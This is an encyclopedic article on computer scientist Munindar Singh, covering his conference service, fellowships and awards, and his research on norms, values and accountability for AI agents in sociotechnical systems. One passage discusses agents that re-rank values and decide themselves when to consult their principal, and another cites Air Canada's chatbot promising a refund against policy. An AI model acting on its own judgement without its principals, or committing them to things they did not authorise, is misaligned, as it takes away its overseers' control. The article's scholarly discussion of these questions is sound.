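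Singh joined the editorial board of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) in 2011. JAIR's *Editorial Team* now lists him as a co-editor of the AI and Society track, which the journal set up to bring scholarly work into the public debate about the effects of AI. He probably joined the track after its launch, since the launch announcement, JAIR's *Track Editors*, lists four other editors but not him.

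### AAMAS and its foundation

The main conference in Singh's field is the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS). He was its finance chair in New York in 2004 and general co-chair in Utrecht in 2005, and he chaired its track for challenges and visions in 2014. He has served on the senior programme committee, which oversees paper reviews. In 2011 he was one of three finalists, out of 78 members, for the committee's best-member award, and in 2023 the conference named him an outstanding member.

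Singh had earlier chaired a workshop on agent theories, architectures and languages (ATAL) in 1997, and he served on its steering committee from 1999. ATAL merged into the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (IFAAMAS), one of the organisations behind the conference, and Singh sat on the foundation's first board of directors from 2007 to 2012. He has been on the editorial board of the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems* since before its first issue in 1998.

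### Honours

Four selective learned societies have elected Singh a fellow. IEEE (2009) may promote no more than 0.1% of its voting members to fellow in a year, and chose 302 people in 2009. ACM (2022) describes its fellows as the top 1% of its members and named 71 for 2021. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) usually looks for at least ten years of sustained contributions, according to NC State University's *Singh Elected AAAI Fellow* (2017). NC State University's *Singh Elected AAAS Fellow* (2020) reports that Singh was one of 489 members whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) honoured in 2020.

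Two further awards came from within his own field. IFAAMAS (2016) honoured his 1998 article on agent communication, and ACM's special interest group on AI gave him a career award (citation in ACM SIGAI, *Munindar Singh*, 2024). Some of the award citations mention *norms*, the standards that one party can hold another to, and *sociotechnical systems*, which combine people and organisations with the software they use.

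| Year | Honour | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | IEEE Fellow | General criterion for fellows: accomplishments that advance engineering, science and technology and bring significant value to society |
| 2016 | IFAAMAS Influential Paper Award | The 1998 article introduced a new approach to modelling communication, based on agents' public behaviour |
| 2017 | AAAI Fellow | Significant contributions to multiagent systems, especially formal accounts of interaction, communication, trust and commitments |
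| 2020 | ACM/SIGAI Autonomous Agents Research Award | Work on interaction protocols, norms and trust, and new ways of thinking formally about sociotechnical systems |
| 2020 | AAAS Fellow | Foundations of multiagent systems and their applications in service-oriented computing, sociotechnical systems and governance |
| 2021 | ACM Fellow | General criterion for fellows: outstanding accomplishments in computing, outstanding service to the computing community, or both |
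| 2021 | Academia Europaea, foreign member | None on Academia Europaea's membership page, which places him in the informatics section |

Election as a fellow shows that experienced people in a field think highly of someone's career. Candidates usually have to be members already, so they are not compared with everyone who might deserve the honour. ACM, for example, requires at least five years of professional membership in the previous ten, according to the Computing Community Consortium. The four fellowships are not independent judgements, since each society considered much the same work. Service can also count, and the ACM SIGAI citation mentions Singh's work for AAMAS, the field's journal and IFAAMAS as well as his research.

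None of these honours shows that a theory is correct. IFAAMAS set up its award in 2006 for influential papers at least ten years old. According to IFAAMAS's *The Influential Paper Award*, the first winners included Cohen and Levesque, for a paper setting out the theory of intention that Singh had spent years attacking. Ten years later IFAAMAS gave Singh the same award for work it called a "major departure" from earlier approaches to agent interaction. The foundation that grew out of the ATAL workshop sponsors the award, and Singh had left the IFAAMAS board only four years before he won. The honour came from a community he had helped to organise, though nothing suggests that he influenced the decision.

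The awards also do not measure practical use. ACM SIGAI says his work has had an impact far beyond agent research, in software engineering and distributed computing, but gives no figures. Industry has so far made little use of formal protocols like his.

NC State has also honoured him as a teacher. In 2021 he received its graduate school's mentoring award, which goes to one person every two years across engineering and the mathematical and physical sciences. He also won a departmental award that autumn. NC State University's *Fall 2021 Carla Savage Award Winner Announced* (2021) quotes from the nomination, which praises him for encouraging independent thinking in student projects and calls his course "great fun".

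## Present role and work on AI ethics

Singh became the SAS Institute Distinguished Professor of Computer Science in 2023. NC State's *CSC News* (2023) announced the appointment in its autumn issue but gave no exact date. The software company SAS endowed the chair in 2001, and the income helps pay for salary, graduate assistants and equipment. Singh had been an Alumni Distinguished Graduate Professor since May 2016, and his own biography still lists both titles.

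In February 2014 he became co-director of the university's Science of Security Lablet, which aims to make cybersecurity more rigorous and reproducible. The US Department of Defense sponsored six such centres, and its listed grant to NC State, worth $3.66 million, ended in August 2023. Singh has probably stopped directing the Lablet. One NC State profile that gives his new title lists him as a core faculty member of the Lablet, and his departmental biography doesn't mention it. Academia Europaea's membership page still lists him as co-director, but it also lists his old chair as his current one.

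His biography describes privacy and accountability as the societal side of cybersecurity. They are also central to his work on ethics.

### Judging the whole system

In *Socially Intelligent Infrastructure*, Singh, Ajmeri and colleagues (2021) proposed studying sociotechnical systems rather than single machines. They called AI research "atomistic" if it focuses, as discussions of AI ethics often do, on what one machine should do in a hard case, such as when a self-driving car cannot avoid hitting somebody. A sociotechnical system has a social tier of people and organisations with their own goals and values, and a technical tier of their agents, data and devices. Singh's ethical questions concern the two tiers together, including whether the system shares things out fairly and whether someone has to answer for failures.

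Food distribution can be unfair even when none of the separate decisions behind it looks unethical. Food banks collect food from grocers, growers and the public and pass it on to pantries, shelters and schools. Every driver might take the most efficient route and every pantry might order sensibly, and one neighbourhood could still end up with food that nobody there eats. NC State lists a $2.02 million National Science Foundation grant for a food-rescue network that learns what households prefer and what donors have, and sends that information up and down the supply chain to reduce waste and distribute food more equitably. A second grant, of $500,000, is for a formal model of the social controls over principals and the technical controls over their agents. Both grants began in October 2021 and have a listed end date of 30 September 2026.

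*Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest account of the theory. Singh wrote it with six others, including his regular collaborators on ethics, Nirav Ajmeri of the University of Bristol and Pradeep Murukannaiah, now at TU Delft. They treat a principal and its agent as a single *actor*. The principal has more to answer for as the agent gains freedom, so a company cannot excuse itself by saying that the software made the decision.

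An actor is motivated by its own values, such as security or care for others, and by norms that come from outside, usually from an organisation. People rank values differently. A norm is looser than a rule in a program because an actor may break it if it can justify doing so.

### A late train

In the summer of 2025, Singh co-organised a week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, where a working group that included him devised an example about two travellers. *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, the seminar report by De Vos, Fornara and colleagues, describes the example. The travellers, Pınar and Jaime, are named after two members of the group. Pınar works in Utrecht and Jaime in São Paulo, and they have agreed to meet at Dagstuhl on a Sunday evening and share a taxi from the nearest station. Utrecht's employees must travel by train to any city less than 700 km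 away. Pınar's train is running late, and the taxi firm closes at 20:00 and doesn't reopen until Monday.

Her agent has to weigh the university's travel rule against her commitment to Jaime, and also consider a taxi booking. A flight would break the rule but might save the meeting. In the group's solution, the agent decides against flying because of the rule, the discomfort and the poor use of public money. The last two reasons were not in the agent's list of norms. A language model supplies them on the spot, and the agent offers them to Pınar and Jaime as an explanation. The agent then works out that a later pick-up would only slightly overrun the taxi firm's hours, so it telephones the firm and negotiates one.

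Suppose the agent had booked the flight. On Ajmeri and colleagues' model, Utrecht could ask Pınar to justify the booking, because her agent would have broken Utrecht's rule. São Paulo could not, because its own travel rule only requires economy class and Pınar doesn't work there. Jaime could demand an explanation only if she broke her promise to him. Pınar might reply to Utrecht that the train would have made her miss an agreed meeting.

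Her reply might excuse her without changing the rule, because Ajmeri and colleagues think a single deviation may be noise. A pattern of deviations is better evidence that a norm no longer fits what people value. If dozens of staff gave the same excuse, Utrecht would have good reason to add an exception for late trains.

### When norms and values conflict

Ajmeri and colleagues sort such conflicts by what clashes with what, and take most of their examples from a pandemic:

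| What conflicts | Example |
|---|---|
| A person's action and that person's own values | Someone gets vaccinated although their religious principles oppose it |
| A person's action and a norm | Someone doesn't wear a mask |
| A person's values and a norm | Vaccination is mandatory for people whose values oppose it |
| A person's values and those of the surrounding group | A lung patient works with people who don't wear masks |
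| A norm and society's values | A vaccination requirement outlives the pandemic |
| A norm and what people do | Most passengers ignore a strict mask rule |

When norms and values mostly agree, the system is in what they call *value-norm equilibrium*. It can lose this equilibrium as people join or leave, or as technology and laws change. The organisation can then revise its norms, or the actors can reconsider their values. The speed of either change matters. People lose trust in norms that change too slowly and cannot coordinate when norms change too quickly.

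Misalignment between norms and people's values is hard to measure. Counting how many people comply with a norm is not enough, because some comply out of belief in it and others out of fear of punishment. Ajmeri and colleagues want indices of misalignment for individuals and groups, tracked over time. They also want to locate two tipping points, one where people's values have shifted so far that the organisation has to change its norms, and another where a norm has become so widely accepted that it changes what people value.

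All of this is a research agenda. The paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas and reports no experiment.

The idea also has a weakness that better measurement would not fix, because norms and values can agree without either being good. A firm is in equilibrium, for example, if all its staff willingly accept a discriminatory hiring rule. Ajmeri and colleagues recognise that disobedience can be healthy, and they want their indices to take account of minorities. That helps if someone inside the firm objects, but if nobody does, only a standard from outside the system can show that the rule is wrong.

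Their plan to influence people's values is also uncomfortable. They would monitor, among other signals, how people respond emotionally to enforcement, which would give an employer a powerful tool. They ask for procedures that are fair, hard to manipulate and transparent to the people affected, but leave designing them to later work.

### Social records for language models

In his contribution to the Dagstuhl seminar, Singh proposed using generative AI to help build sociotechnical systems, because it makes people's knowledge easier to turn into formal models. He also wanted to give current AI toolkits more "social intelligence". The working group behind the train example, whose ten members included Chopra and Yolum, took up the second idea.

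They complained that many products sold as multiagent systems merely divide one task among several chatbots. They argued that, from a general point of view, such a product is indistinguishable from a single agent. It has no explicit record of what it owes to anyone. They cited a dispute that went to a tribunal in British Columbia after Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a refund, contrary to the airline's policy. They asked whether a language model can recognize when something it says to a user amounts to a commitment.

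Their proposed agent therefore keeps a separate record of norms, commitments, preferences and consent. Software could use the record in two ways:

- It could check the model's draft reply and block or amend it before the customer sees it.
- It could add the relevant norms to the model's instructions before the model writes anything.

Checking afterwards looks safer because it can work even when the model doesn't follow its instructions. However, the checker has to identify a friendly sentence about refunds as a commitment. De Vos and colleagues list translation between ordinary and formal language as an unsolved problem.

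According to Singh's speaker profile on the events website Sessionize, norms can capture "semantic guardrails for AI". The profile does not define the phrase, but the refund case suggests it may mean guardrails that stop a message because of what it would commit the airline to, whereas a simple guardrail might block certain words or topics.

The group did not build or test its design, and noted that testing would be awkward. If an agent behaves well, the separate record may have prevented a mistake, or the model may have got it right without the record. Running the same cases with the record switched off would help show which happened. Joshi and colleagues did test their shopping agent, but the software around it enforced only the protocol and did not check whether a purchase would break an employer's spending rules.

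The group also wrote that language-model agents showed no form of social awareness. It cited results from GPT-4 and models from around the same time, and today's models would probably handle a late train much better. The argument for a separate record still holds, because a company needs to know what its agent has promised, however tactful the agent is.

### Two objections

Singh and Chopra have described accountability in terms of what principals can expect of one another. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) accept that norms and commitments are important for accountability but argue that they are not enough. Drawing on research into public administration, they divide accountability into three phases. One party gives an account of what it did, the other questions it, and a judgement follows, perhaps with a remedy. An agent must therefore decide in advance what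 records to keep and be able to explain itself when someone challenges its first answer, which a list of norms does not equip it to do.

They illustrate this with a fictional earthquake. A supply robot gives way to a rescue robot, takes another route and runs into an obstacle that was not on its map. The delivery is hours late, and injured people get worse. The human operator asks the robot why it chose that route and why it did not request a new aerial survey. The robot replies that its norm allows a survey only if the map is at least a day old, and this one was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour.

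The robot has obeyed its norms throughout, so software that looked only for violations would find nothing. The operator discovers the bad norm by asking a second and a third question. The scenario also shows that the operator can make mistakes. The operator tells the mapping drones to postpone maintenance so that they can fly more often, and a few days later several stop working. The operator's supervisor then demands an explanation.

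I find no conflict between this objection and the goal of revising norms, which Ajmeri and colleagues share. Their proposal lacks a worked-out method for the questioning. Matteo Baldoni and colleagues have built part of such a method, in which agreements record who may demand an account, from whom and under what conditions. Cranefield and Oren reply that this covers only the first phase and suits agents that are fairly similar. Their own alternative is still a list of research problems.

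Judith Simon of the University of Hamburg, who introduced the Dagstuhl participants to ethics, made the more basic objection that people cannot delegate ethics to machines, because it takes judgement about particular situations. For example, removing bias from a system cannot protect every possible group, so somebody has to make a political choice about which harms matter most. According to Singh's biography, however, AI needs "psychosocial capabilities" for moral decision making, which presupposes that machines will make moral decisions.

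The two positions overlap a good deal in practice. Simon wants designers to ask which values matter to whom and how to put them into practice. Singh also starts from the needs of the people involved, and he leaves the principal answerable for the result. They disagree most about agents that reconsider values. Ajmeri and colleagues would let an agent re-rank values and consult its principal "when necessary". If the agent decides when consultation is necessary, it is already making the kind of judgement that Simon would keep for people.

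### University programmes and regulation

According to his NC State biography, Singh founded the university's work on AI ethics and safety by bringing together researchers from engineering, the humanities and social sciences, management and education. This presumably refers to the university's efforts in general, because the CASE Initiative's *Organizational Team* lists the philosopher Veljko Dubljević as founding director of the university's initiative on AI in society and ethics. Singh is also leading an attempt to launch an interdisciplinary graduate programme on AI in Society.

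He sits on the seven-member committee of a project on AI in hiring, with colleagues from sociology, English, marketing, law and the careers service. NC State's *Promoting Student Success in the AI Job Market* describes a spring 2026 survey of undergraduates on how they use AI to look for work, how comfortable they are with employers using it, and what they think about regulating it. The committee planned to present preliminary results at a symposium that May, followed by a student workshop in the autumn and public talks into spring 2027.

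Singh linked his research to regulation when he received the SAS chair. He said that what people need from AI depends on their goals, values, norms and attitudes to risk, and that traditional methods cannot handle these while a system is running. He said his research "can enable new regulatory regimes to ensure that AI is used for good." In that statement, he did not name a law or regulator, or say which risks from AI he considers most serious.
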